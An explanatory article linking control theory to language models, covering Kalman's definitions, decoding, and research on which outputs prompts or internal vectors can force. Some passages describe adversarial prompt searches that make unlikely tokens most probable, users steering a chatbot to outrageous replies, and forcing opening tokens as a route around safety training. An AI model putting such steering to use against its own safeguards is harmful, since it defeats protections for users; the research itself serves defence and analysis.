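# Controllability of language model outputs: from control theory to steering methods

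## Controllability in control theory, and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People usually want a particular kind of text from it, such as a formal letter or a reply without insults, and researchers have devised many methods for getting one. Controllability concerns whether any permitted intervention would make the model produce that kind of text, which is a separate problem from finding the intervention. A search may fail because no such intervention exists, in which case a better search will not help, or because it missed one that does exist.

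The term "controllability" comes from control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with steering systems that change over time, such as aircraft and chemical plants. Researchers on text generation were writing about "controllable generation" by 2019, but no one applied control theory's formal definition to a language model until 2023. The earlier researchers used the word more loosely, calling a model "controllable" if it had some way to influence its output, regardless of which outputs that could produce.

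### The classical definitions

The formal definition of controllability dates from Rudolf Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960). In Kalman's terms, the plant is the thing one wants to steer, such as a car, an airplane, or a chemical reactor. A control input is anything an outside party can set to influence the plant, such as the position of a car's steering wheel. The state is everything about the plant at one moment that its next step depends on. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) gives the example of moving particles, whose state is their present positions and momenta, regardless of how they came to have them. Often one cannot measure the whole state. The output is what one can measure, such as the speed on a speedometer, and the readout is the function that turns the state into the output.

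The reachable set of a starting state contains every state that some permitted sequence of inputs can bring about from there. A system is controllable if every target is reachable from every starting state in finite time. If only certain targets matter, one can ask instead whether the system is controllable on that set, and *GenCtrl* (2026) applies this form of the definition to generative models. Kalman's 1960 definition was slightly narrower, requiring only that some input bring each state to zero. Controllability to zero and controllability to every target can differ for the linear systems described below, but Kalman's *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968) gave a condition under which they agree, and both examples below meet it.

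LaSalle (1986), in *The control of linear systems. Controllability*, credits the idea of controllability to several mathematicians and engineers working independently in the United States and the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. They were mostly trying to bring a machine to a desired state in the shortest possible time. Kalman dated his own definition to the first part of 1959, but conceded that the Soviet mathematician Gamkrelidze had come "very close to an explicit definition" in 1957.

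### A test for linear systems

For one large class of systems, a short calculation settles the question. In a linear system the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the input:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t).$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state, a list of $n$ numbers, $u(t)$ is the input and $y(t)$ the output. The matrix $A$ describes how the state develops by itself, $B$ describes where the input enters, and $C$ is the readout. Suppose the system starts at zero. After one step its state is $Bu(0)$. After two steps it is $ABu(0) + Bu(1)$, and after three $A^2Bu(0) + ABu(1) + Bu(2)$. Whatever the inputs, the state is always a combination of the columns of $B$, $AB$, $A^2B$ and so on. Every state is therefore reachable exactly when those columns point in $n$ independent directions:

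$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,B,\; AB,\; \dots,\; A^{n-1}B\,] = n.$$

The list can stop at $A^{n-1}B$ because further columns never add a new direction. So if a target can't be reached from zero in $n$ steps, it can't be reached in any number of steps. Starting from a nonzero state only adds a known shift, which the inputs can cancel.

Take an object on a line, with its position as the first coordinate of the state and its velocity as the second. At each step the position increases by the velocity, and the input changes the velocity:

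$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ are independent, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. Suppose the object starts at rest at zero and the target is $(3,1)$. Two inputs take it to the state $(u(0),\, u(0)+u(1))$, so the first must be 3 and the second −2. The first input takes the state to $(0,3)$. At the next step, the position rises to 3 and the second input reduces the velocity to 1. One step would not be enough, because a single input changes only the velocity.

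Now take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both columns lie along the first axis, so the rank is 1 and the system is not controllable. The input can set the first coordinate to any value in a single step. The second coordinate shrinks by a fifth at every step regardless of the input, so a starting value of 1 becomes 0.8, 0.64, then 0.512, and a starting value of 0 stays at 0. Starting from the origin, the system can therefore reach $(3,0)$ in one step but can never reach $(3,1)$.

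In each of these systems, the input acts directly on only one coordinate. In the moving object, $A$ passes the effect on from velocity to position, while in the diagonal system it passes nothing on. Kalman's 1968 lectures contain the general result that any linear system of this kind splits into a part that inputs can steer fully and a part that they cannot affect. The split is easy to see in a diagonal matrix, but has to be calculated in a large system where every coordinate is mixed into every other.

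### What controllability leaves open

Controllability means that a suitable input exists, but that input may have to be very large. Kalman showed that an input can return a controllable continuous-time linear system to zero in any nonzero time, however short, but in general a shorter time requires a larger input. Limits on the input can increase the time needed to reach a target or make the target unreachable. If every input to the moving object must lie between −1 and 1, the inputs 1, 1 and −1 still take it from rest to $(3,1)$, but in three steps instead of two. In an example from *Classical controllability*, the state is a single number, and the input sets its rate of change and can't be negative. The state can therefore never decrease, so no input takes it from 1 to 0.

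Controllability also doesn't guarantee that a system can stay in a state it reaches. At $(3,1)$ the object still has a velocity of 1, so its position at the next step will be 4 whatever the input. The definition doesn't restrict the route either. The object passed through a velocity of 3 on its way, and the target counts as reachable even if that velocity would have wrecked the machine. The definition also doesn't specify who chooses the input. An intruder with the same access as the owner can drive the system to the same states, so a high degree of controllability is not evidence of safety.

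Controlling a system's output is different from controlling its state. Kalman's 1960 paper has an example in which the output can be controlled but the state cannot. Two identical units run in parallel on the same input, and the output is the sum of their states. In a step-by-step version, each unit halves its state and then adds the input. A single input can give the sum any value, but the difference between the units halves at every step whatever the input is, so most pairs of states cannot be reached. This does not matter to someone who cares only about the sum. Most people who want to steer a language model are in that position, since they want the text to be formal or polite and have no preference about the numbers inside the model. Conversely, full control of the state does not make every output value available if the readout does not depend on part of the state or can take only a few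 values.

Inputs can be fixed in advance or can depend on what happens as the system runs. The inputs 3 and −2 are fixed in advance. If a disturbance leaves the object with a velocity of 2.5 after the first step instead of 3, applying −2 as planned takes it to $(2.5,\, 0.5)$. Under feedback control, the controller measures the state as the system runs and recomputes the input from the measurement. A controller that observes $(2.5,\, 0.5)$ can apply a further input of 0.5 and reach $(3,1)$ one step late. Feedback requires measuring the state, however, and Kalman warned that constraints may prevent anyone from measuring all the state variables at once.

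In a linear continuous-time system with constant matrices, feedback from the state can produce any desired pattern of growth and decay if and only if the system is controllable. Feedback can therefore make every deviation die out in a controllable system of this kind. Kalman listed the equivalence among the main theorems of the subject. No comparable theorem covers arbitrary nonlinear systems, and language models are nonlinear.

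### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises the number $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. With logits $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and a setting $\tau$, the temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

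$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}.$$

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses an example with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for". At temperature 1, the probabilities are computed from the unscaled logits. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely word, and raising it makes the probabilities more even.

| Next word | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
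|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all", so the same prompt always gives the same text. According to Jurafsky and Martin, that text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. At temperature 1, it picks rare tokens often enough to spoil sentences, because a real vocabulary has many of them and their combined probability is significant. A temperature somewhat below 1 is a common compromise. The program then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

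The choice of decoding rule matters for controllability. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero (the zeros in the table come from rounding), so under plain sampling any text has some chance of appearing after any prompt. Since the model can trivially produce any text in this sense, a useful test of controllability must require that some input either makes the text the greedy choice or raises its probability above a stated level.

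A stack of layers produces the logits. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and each layer then revises these vectors. The vectors at each layer are called activations. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes the standard design, in which each layer makes two revisions. An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small neural network then reworks each position separately. Both add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. If someone adds something to a vector at one layer, the addition therefore carries through to later layers, which also respond to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into the logits for the next token.

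The definition of a language model's state depends on what counts as a step. If a step is one new token, the state is the text so far. If a step is one layer, the state is the activations, and the process ends after a fixed number of steps. Amo Alonso and Pavone treat these as nested loops, in which the model runs through all its layers to produce each token and runs the token loop to its end to produce each turn of a conversation.

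Strict control of the state is impossible in the token loop because text only accumulates. No input leads from a longer text back to a shorter one, just as no non-negative input could bring the number in the earlier example down from 1 to 0. A useful definition of controllability for language models therefore has to set its targets in the output, whether the target is the next token, the reply, or a score that some readout gives the reply.

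### Where an outside party can intervene

People can act on this process at four points. The earliest is training, which sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside its layers. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training: pretraining on enormous amounts of text, instruction tuning on examples of requests with good responses, and preference alignment, which rewards responses that raters, usually people, have marked as better. Changing the training data or the weights affects everything the model writes afterwards.

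The prompt is the easiest place to intervene. Changing it leaves the weights alone and alters only the context and, through it, the activations. The company that offers a chatbot normally puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, these ran to 1,700 words. For the user, these instructions are part of the starting state, not the control input. Even when a prompt that produces the desired output exists, it may be hard to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, and there is no equation to solve for the right one as there was for the moving object.

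Someone with access to the running model can also change its activations, for instance by adding a vector at a chosen layer, or change the logits just before softmax. In the toy vocabulary, adding 1 to the logit of "your" raises its probability at temperature 1 from 0.15 to 0.32 and reduces the probabilities of the other three words by the same factor. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, groups applications of control theory by whether they optimise the input, edit the parameters (the weights) or intervene on activations. It describes the two fields as converging faster from 2023 onward.

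Amo Alonso and Pavone argue for intervening while the model runs, because retraining takes a great deal of computing, small changes to the weights can undo its effects, and nobody can list in advance every situation the model will meet. The last reason is stronger as an argument about guarantees than about ordinary behaviour, since a trained model often responds sensibly to situations that its training data never contained. But training cannot check a particular text as the model produces it.

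Control at run time is feedback only when the input depends on a measurement of what the model has just done. For example, that measurement might determine the next prompt, or the size of a vector that a program adds at every token. A prompt written once is a fixed input, and so is a vector of constant size.

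## The prompt as a control input: formal definitions and what short prompts can reach

The first two groups to apply control theory's definitions to language models, both in 2023, treated the prompt, which any chatbot user can choose, as the control input. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) argued that a user can steer a well-trained model to any meaning. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied prompts without reference to meaning. They proved a limit on what a prompt can do inside one layer of a model, and measured how often a prompt of at most ten tokens can force a chosen next token.

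### Steering among meanings

In early 2023, users led a public chatbot into replies that readers found spooky or outrageous, and its operator limited access to it. Soatto and colleagues asked whether a user could steer such a chatbot into any state, and whether its designer could prevent that. They defined the possible targets as meanings rather than every string of tokens, because nearly all strings are gibberish.

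In their definition, a meaning is an equivalence class of sentences, a set of sentences that some classifier puts in the same class. "It is raining" and "rain is falling" have the same meaning if the classifier groups them together. A classifier that only separates toxic sentences from harmless ones gives two meanings. People have to supply the classes, in practice by labelling or ranking examples, because the text itself does not determine them. A sentence counts as meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the Internet, each longer than a single token.

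Since sampling can produce any text after any prompt, Soatto and colleagues require almost certain reachability, which means that for every meaningful sentence, some prompt must lead the model to produce it with probability close to 1 within a limited number of steps. When the target is a meaning, the model may produce any sentence in that meaning's class.

The paper defines the state as the most recent tokens, up to the length of the model's context window, which is the most text the model can process at once. When a new token arrives, the oldest one drops out. The state therefore has a fixed size and can return to an earlier value, which would be impossible if the text only accumulated. The user and the model take turns, and in the simplified version that the paper analyses, each writes one token per turn.

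Their first theorem gives a necessary condition for control. Suppose a user wants the window to end in a particular run of tokens. The user writes the last token, but the model has to write the one before it, and the target also fixes the tokens just before that, so only the older part of the window is free to vary. The user therefore has control only if, whatever the recent tokens are, the function from the older text to the model's next token is surjective, meaning that for every possible token, some older text makes the model write it.

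The second theorem guarantees control if the model's next token is a bijective function of the token at a certain position in the window, whatever the other tokens are. This means that when the other tokens are fixed, each choice of that token produces a different next token, and every token in the vocabulary can be produced. The user can then set the end of the window to any tokens they choose.

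Real models almost certainly fail the second condition. Changing one word far back in a long conversation usually leaves the most likely next word unchanged, so many inputs share an output. Soatto and colleagues postulated that a well-trained model, viewed as a map from meanings to meanings, is effectively a bijection, but they did not try to prove that trained models meet the second condition. The postulate is about whole contexts grouped by meaning, so it does not by itself establish the condition on single tokens that the theorem needs. They called it the "most fragile element" of their analysis and wrote that testing it would take experiments on a larger scale than was then feasible.

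The conclusion that trained models are controllable depends on the postulate, because the paper's definition of a well-trained model, read literally, is too weak to support it. A model is well trained if, for some threshold above zero, every sentence that it produces with at least that probability is meaningful. If the threshold is higher than the probability of the model's most likely sentence, there are no sentences to check and any model passes. A model that gave the same sensible reply to every prompt would also pass, though no prompt could change its output.

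The paper's experiments test a different assumption, that a language model can judge the meaning of a complete sentence. After seeing two examples, Alpaca-7B picked the answer people preferred in 68.9% of pairs from one dataset. Always giving the same label would have scored 57.3%, and a model trained specifically for the task scored 76.7%. On another dataset, Alpaca-7B did barely better than chance. None of the experiments involved steering a model to a chosen meaning.

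A later paper, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), shows that different prompts lead to different activations, so someone who has the activations can recover the exact prompt. This result does not bear on the postulate, which is about the output text, because two prompts with different activations can still lead to the same reply.

### Can the designer block what the user can reach?

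Soatto and colleagues used the same formalism for defence. An adversary tries to bring the chatbot to a toxic sentence in as few turns as possible. The designer has a second control input and tries to make this take as many turns as possible, while changing harmless replies as little as possible. They compared the task to steering a robot around obstacles. The designer can simulate continuations of a half-finished sentence to estimate its chance of ending up toxic, so the chatbot can change course before that happens. Soatto and colleagues did not expect anyone to compute the best strategy for a real chatbot without further assumptions. They also argued that a chatbot has to learn from toxic text to recognise it, and that one trained only on harmless text would be easier to steer towards toxic output.

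However, controllability does not imply that a defence is possible. If a user could reach every meaning from every context, they could do so whatever instructions the system prompt contained. To block a region, the designer has to change the system itself, for instance by altering how it samples tokens or by filtering its replies, and then work out again what the user can reach. The defence also does not block toxic sentences that the classifier misses.

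### Any text as a state

Bhargava and colleagues objected that a theory restricted to meaningful sentences is hard to apply because it leaves out unusual inputs and outputs. Their own definitions cover every string of tokens. The accompanying blog post, *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, describes the practical problem they had in mind. Someone who builds software around a language model writes the system prompt, but users and outside programs supply the rest of the text. The question is whether the builder can still get the desired output with a limited number of tokens.

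In their formulation, the state $x(t)$ is the whole sequence of tokens so far. The control input $u(t)$ is either one token or nothing, written $\varnothing$. The state changes by the rule

$$x(t+1) = \begin{cases} x(t) + u(t) & \text{if } u(t) \neq \varnothing, \\ x(t) + x' & \text{if } u(t) = \varnothing, \end{cases}$$

where the plus sign means "followed by" and $x'$ is a token that the model generates. The readout returns the last $r$ tokens. An output is reachable from a starting text $x_0$ if some input leads to it, and the system is output controllable if every sequence of tokens is reachable from every starting text. To avoid having to deal with chance, Bhargava and colleagues assumed greedy decoding.

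They listed three ways in which language models differ from the systems that control theorists usually study. A language model's time and state are discrete, whereas the position of an aircraft varies continuously. The model's state grows with every token, whereas an aircraft's state always has the same number of coordinates. Finally, each new token comes either from the user or from the model, whereas an aircraft keeps moving while the pilot operates the controls.

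The last difference creates a loophole. Since the input can add tokens to the text, a user could type the desired answer and the readout would return it. Bhargava and colleagues excluded this case by requiring the model to write all $r$ output tokens itself, immediately after the prompt and the starting text. A user could still put the answer in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. That is one reason to limit the prompt to a maximum of $k$ tokens, and another is that longer prompts take more computing.

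The prompt can go before or after the starting text. Bhargava and colleagues put it before, which suits someone who writes a system prompt or wants a model to continue a given passage. Their experiments do not cover the case of a chatbot user, whose message comes after the system prompt.

### A limit on one attention layer

Their theorem concerns a layer's attention step, which computes at each position a weighted average of vectors, one from each token. Take one position in the starting text. In slightly simplified notation, let $\bar{x}$ be the average over the starting text alone, which is what the layer would produce without a prompt, and let $g$ be the total weight of those tokens before normalisation. Let $\bar{u}$ and $a$ be the same quantities for the prompt. The output is then

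$$y = \frac{g\,\bar{x} + a\,\bar{u}}{g + a}.$$

Given a target vector $y^*$, the vector $\bar{x}$ splits into a part along the target and a part at right angles to it, $\bar{x}_\perp$. The output can equal the target only if the prompt exactly cancels this second, misaligned part, so that $g\,\bar{x}_\perp + a\,\bar{u}_\perp = 0$.

The prompt's power to cancel is limited. The theorem assumes that the vectors representing prompt tokens have at most some length $M_u$. The layer's value matrix can stretch a vector by at most a factor $\sigma_v$, its largest singular value, so each prompt token contributes a vector no longer than $\sigma_v M_u$. The weight of each prompt token is at most $e^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ depends on the layer's other matrices and on the lengths of the token vectors. With $k$ tokens, the prompt can therefore offset at most $k e^{\alpha} \sigma_v M_u$. Dividing by $g$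 gives the theorem: no prompt of $k$ tokens reaches the target if

$$\|\bar{x}_\perp\| > k\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \frac{e^{\alpha}\,\sigma_v M_u}{g}.$$

Suppose the misaligned part has length 2.0 and $\gamma$ is 0.3. Six prompt tokens can offset at most 1.8, so no prompt of up to six tokens reaches the target. Seven tokens could offset up to 2.1, so the theorem no longer rules the target out. A seven-token prompt may still fail, because the bound assumes that every prompt token receives the greatest possible weight and pushes in exactly the right direction. If the starting text's tokens receive more weight, $g$ rises and $\gamma$ falls, so the theorem rules out more targets. A remark in the paper's appendix incorrectly reverses this relationship.

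The theorem covers a single attention layer whose inputs have bounded length. Bhargava and colleagues left extending it to a whole model, with its many layers and the other steps between them, as an open problem. The theorem also rules out only exact vectors. Many different vectors lead to the same most probable token, so showing that one of them is unreachable does not show that the token is unreachable.

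Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, analysed whole networks and reached a very different result. They asked whether every output vector has some input that produces it. Softmax attention by itself does not reliably have this property, which fits the limit that Bhargava and colleagues found. But modern models put attention inside a block that computes

$$h(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x,$$

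where LN, layer normalisation, rescales a vector to a standard size. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that such a block can produce any output whatever, as long as $f$ is continuous. To produce a target $y$, one needs an $x$ that equals $y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. Because LN keeps its results within a bounded region, $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ can't be longer than some length $M$. The rule that sends $x$ to $y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ therefore maps a large enough ball into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the required input. A stack of blocks that can each produce any output can also produce any output.

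The two theorems do not conflict, because they allow different control inputs. Bhargava and colleagues held the starting text fixed and limited the size of the prompt vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab let the outside party choose the input vector at every position, with any size, whether or not it corresponds to a real token. They stated that their result does not directly apply to ordinary prompts. They demonstrated it by finding input vectors that made the final layer of GPT-2, a model from 2019, yield a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. The proof shows only that such inputs exist, and finding them may be hard. Their result is stronger as a warning about what safety training can guarantee against someone with access to a model's internals than as a description of what a chatbot user can do.

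### How often short prompts succeeded

Testing controllability literally would require checking every starting text and every output, which is impossible, so Bhargava and colleagues used a statistical measure instead. It is defined on a dataset of pairs, each consisting of a starting text and a target output. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on that dataset if, for at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the pairs, some prompt of at most $k$ tokens can reach the target. For example, if ten tokens are enough for 97% of the pairs, the model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable with $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$. The result depends on the dataset as much as on the model, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which dataset was used.

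They tested Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, three open models of the time. The starting texts were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the target was always a single token. For each pair of text and target, a program tried many prompts, kept the changes that made the target more probable, and allowed longer prompts if short ones failed. The prompts did not have to read as normal language. The table gives the number of pairs and the share of targets for which the program found a prompt of at most ten tokens.

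| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in Wikitext | 97.2% of 5,000 | 98.6% of 5,000 | 97.0% of 500 |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | 89.4% of 1,875 | 85.5% of 1,875 | 85.7% of 750 |
| Drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% of 616 | not tested | not tested |

The headline figure of 97% comes from the easiest of these tests. The model often already assigns a high probability to the true next token, so the prompt may need to change little. When the targets came from anywhere in the vocabulary, the search failed more than half the time. The second test is also smaller than its number of pairs suggests, since they use only 25 different starting texts for the smaller models and 10 for Falcon-40b. The difference between the two Falcon models in the first test could easily be due to chance. Bhargava and colleagues cautioned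 against comparing model families, because Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens and Llama's about 30,000.

More surprisingly, in the test with evenly drawn targets, the reachable tokens needed prompts of about the same length regardless of their initial probability. Some of the tokens that were initially least likely for Falcon-7b became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. A developer therefore can't rely on an output being rare to keep users from eliciting it. In the first two tests, each additional prompt token reduced the share of failures by a roughly constant factor, though Bhargava and colleagues did not know whether this would continue beyond ten tokens.

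### What a failed search means

A successful search proves that a target is reachable, but a failed search does not prove that it is unreachable, so the percentages in the table are lower bounds on the share of targets the models can reach. The attention theorem gives an upper bound on the reachable set, because it identifies some targets that are certainly unreachable and leaves the rest undecided. If the two bounds met, they would determine the reachable set exactly, but they are far from meeting because the theorem is about vectors in one layer and the searches are about tokens from a whole model. The search did not reach 54% of the evenly drawn targets, and nobody knows how many of those are unreachable.

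For linear systems, a short calculation settles such questions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that language models are unlikely to have an equivalent. Given a model, a starting text, a desired answer and a limit on the prompt's length, deciding whether a suitable hard prompt (one made of real tokens) exists is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed prompt, but no known method quickly decides every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The result also holds for greedy decoding, and even for a single text and answer.

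This result applies to the worst case. The proof builds special models in which finding the prompt amounts to solving a hard logic puzzle, and finding prompts for the models people use may be much easier. The high success rates on Wikitext suggest that it often is. Still, researchers should not expect a general, efficient test that can determine whether a prompt exists every time a search fails.

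### From one token to a passage

Forcing the first token of an output can make some continuations much more likely, because the model continues from its own words. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that many attacks on safety training rely on this. But making a continuation more likely gives much less control than determining a whole passage, and a simple counting argument shows how much less.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to exactly one reply after a given starting text. There are vastly more prompts than single-token targets, so counting alone does not rule out reaching every such target. But there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token passages, so ten-token prompts can reach at most one in $10^{47}$ of them. Sampling hardly changes this, because each prompt can reach at most two passages if a passage counts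 as reached only when its probability is at least one half. Yu and colleagues proved more generally that if prompts must be shorter than the answer by a fixed proportion, some answers are out of reach for any model once the answers are long enough.

So no language model is output controllable with prompts of limited length if the targets include every sequence of tokens. But most of those sequences are gibberish, and we can't tell by counting which sensible passages are out of reach. Soatto and colleagues therefore had a good reason to restrict the targets, even if their argument for controllability is weak.

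Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, tested how the length of reachable passages depends on the length of the prompt. They used soft prompts, which are lists of vectors that a program adjusts freely and that need not match any real tokens. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) had already used a counting argument to show that soft prompts of fixed length leave some outputs out of reach. A vector can take infinitely many values on paper, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision. If each vector has $d$ numbers and the model can distinguish $q$ values of each, there are only $q^{dm}$ different prompts of $m$ vectors. There are $V^n$ passages of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$. Some passages must therefore be unreachable once

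$$n > m \cdot \frac{d \ln q}{\ln V}.$$

With 1,000 numbers per vector, 1,000 distinguishable values per number and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit is about 640 tokens of text for each prompt vector. For a prompt made of real tokens, the same reasoning gives a limit of about one token of text per prompt token. Beyond the limit, the share of passages that prompts can reach shrinks exponentially with passage length.

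Meyer and colleagues kept each model's weights fixed and optimised between one and five prompt vectors to make the model reproduce a given passage exactly under greedy decoding. They used small models from several families, including Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, and tested 20 passages for each combination of prompt and passage length. The success rate stayed high up to a certain passage length and then fell sharply. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, the length at which half the attempts succeeded rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. Passages from books stayed reachable at greater lengths than random strings of tokens, probably because a model can already predict much of a normal text, so less has to come from the prompt. For seven models, the best version of the theoretical limit was between 4.6 and 10.8 times the measured limit for book passages.

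Only the limits in these results carry over to text prompts. The embeddings of real tokens are a small subset of the possible vectors, so if no soft prompt can reach a passage, no text prompt of the same length can either. But a successful soft prompt does not show that a text prompt would work. The limits also apply to sampling. If a passage has a probability above one half, every token in it must be the model's most probable choice at that point, so greedy decoding would produce it too. So if no prompt of a given length makes greedy decoding produce a passage, no prompt of that length gives the passage a probability above one half.

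Meyer and colleagues also argued that, for any given model, nearly all passages beyond some length are unreachable with prompts of any length. This requires the stronger assumption that the model can distinguish only finitely many inputs, however long they are. Their evidence here is less direct. They trained models to copy random strings of length up to 50 and found that accuracy collapsed at some greater length. The theory predicts this collapse, but models often do badly on inputs longer than those they trained on, so it may have a different cause.

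### One prompt for many texts

In the experiments of Bhargava and colleagues, the search could find a different prompt for each starting text. This matches the classical definition, in which the input may depend on the starting state. Writing a system prompt is harder, because the same prompt has to work for every user message. Yu and colleagues studied this case, and their results depend on how long the prompt is compared with the answer.

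If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, it may determine how the answer begins, but on average it barely changes the token probabilities in a very long answer. If the prompt is much longer than the answer, the model tends to give the same answer to all user messages that have the same length and last token. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's, although they proved only that some models avoid both problems this way.

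These results describe what happens as lengths grow without limit, and they do not give the length at which a particular model would start to be affected. Claude Opus 4 could still give different short answers to different questions despite its long system prompt, so for models like it, the prompt must take over only at much greater lengths. The claim that the effect of short prompts fades also seems to conflict with everyday experience, since a brief request for a reply in French can determine the language of a long answer. One explanation is that in the theorem the model is fixed first and the answer is then made long enough for the prompt's effect to vanish, which may be far longer than anything people ask for.

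A prompt that works on a set of test messages may also fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues proved that the number of test messages must grow in proportion to the prompt's length for the measured success rate to be reliable for every model and every kind of message. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, their formula gives about 94,000 test messages to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the measured rate is within ten percentage points of the true one. The number is this large because the guarantee has to hold for any prompt a search might pick, including one that fits the test messages by luck. Someone who writes a prompt before testing it on fresh messages needs far fewer.

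Most people who write prompts would accept many different texts. Someone who asks for a formal letter will accept any of an enormous number of letters, and a single prompt may be enough to get one of them. The counting argument does not apply to this kind of target, because the target is a huge set of texts rather than one exact passage. *GenCtrl* applies the definitions to such targets, with a measured attribute of the text as the output.

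## Measuring which attribute values a conversation can reach

In *GenCtrl*, Emily Cheng and colleagues measured which values of an attribute, such as a formality score of 0.3, a user can get from a model through ordinary requests, and whether this depends on how the conversation began. They found that some models can produce every value of an attribute but don't reliably produce the one a user asks for. Their method needs only the model's replies, not its weights or activations.

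### From conversations to a controllable set

Cheng and colleagues treat each turn of a conversation, a user message and the model's reply, as one step. The user's messages are the control inputs, and the readout gives each reply a score. The starting text is whatever precedes the first request, such as a greeting. They call each reply a state, but in the classical sense the state is the whole conversation, because the next reply depends on everything written so far.

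Users of the method must first choose a distribution of requests. In the formality experiment, a program drew a random number between 0 and 1 and asked the model for a story with that formality score. If the reply missed the target, the program used a fixed template to give the model the requested score and its reply's score, and asked it to try again. This experiment measured what one plain form of request achieves, whereas Bhargava and colleagues had searched for any prompt that worked.

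A model can write only countably many texts, so most exact scores between 0 and 1 don't match any text. The method therefore divides the range into $N$ bins and counts a value as reached if some reply scores within a tolerance $\gamma$ of it. With a tolerance of 0.1, formality has ten bins. The guarantee does not cover bins that random requests reach with probability below a cut-off $p$.

The program then draws $k$ starting texts at random and runs $m$ conversations from each. For each starting text, the scores at the last turn, widened by the tolerance, form the estimated reachable set. The values that appear in all $k$ reachable sets make up the estimated controllable set. Its coverage is the share of the range that it contains.

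### How many conversations the estimate needs

Take a bin that random requests hit with probability at least $p$. One conversation misses it with probability at most $1-p$, and all $m$ conversations miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. With $N$ such bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this chance below $\delta_R$, the program needs

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta_R/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

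conversations from each starting text. With 10 bins, $p = 0.05$ and $\delta_R = 0.001$, the fraction is 179.6, so 180 conversations are enough.

A similar argument gives the number of starting texts. Cheng and colleagues call a value $\alpha$-controllable if at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of starting texts can reach it. A value that falls short of this appears in all $k$ reachable sets with probability below $(1-\alpha)^k$. The bound is

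$$k \ge \frac{\ln(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\ln(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the amount of error that the user tolerates in the estimated set and $\delta_C$ is the tolerated chance of exceeding it. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = \delta_C = 0.05$, the result is 56.9, so the program needs 57 starting texts and 10,260 conversations in all.

The guarantee holds only if all 57 reachable sets are complete, so their confidences multiply, and the overall confidence is at least $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$. Setting $\delta_R$ to the customary 0.05 would give 95% confidence in each reachable set, but the factor for all 57 would be only $0.95^{57}$, or about 0.05. The table shows the effect of smaller values of $\delta_R$ with 57 starting texts.

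| $\delta_R$ | Conversations per starting text | Total | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 104 | 5,928 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 135 | 7,695 | 54% |
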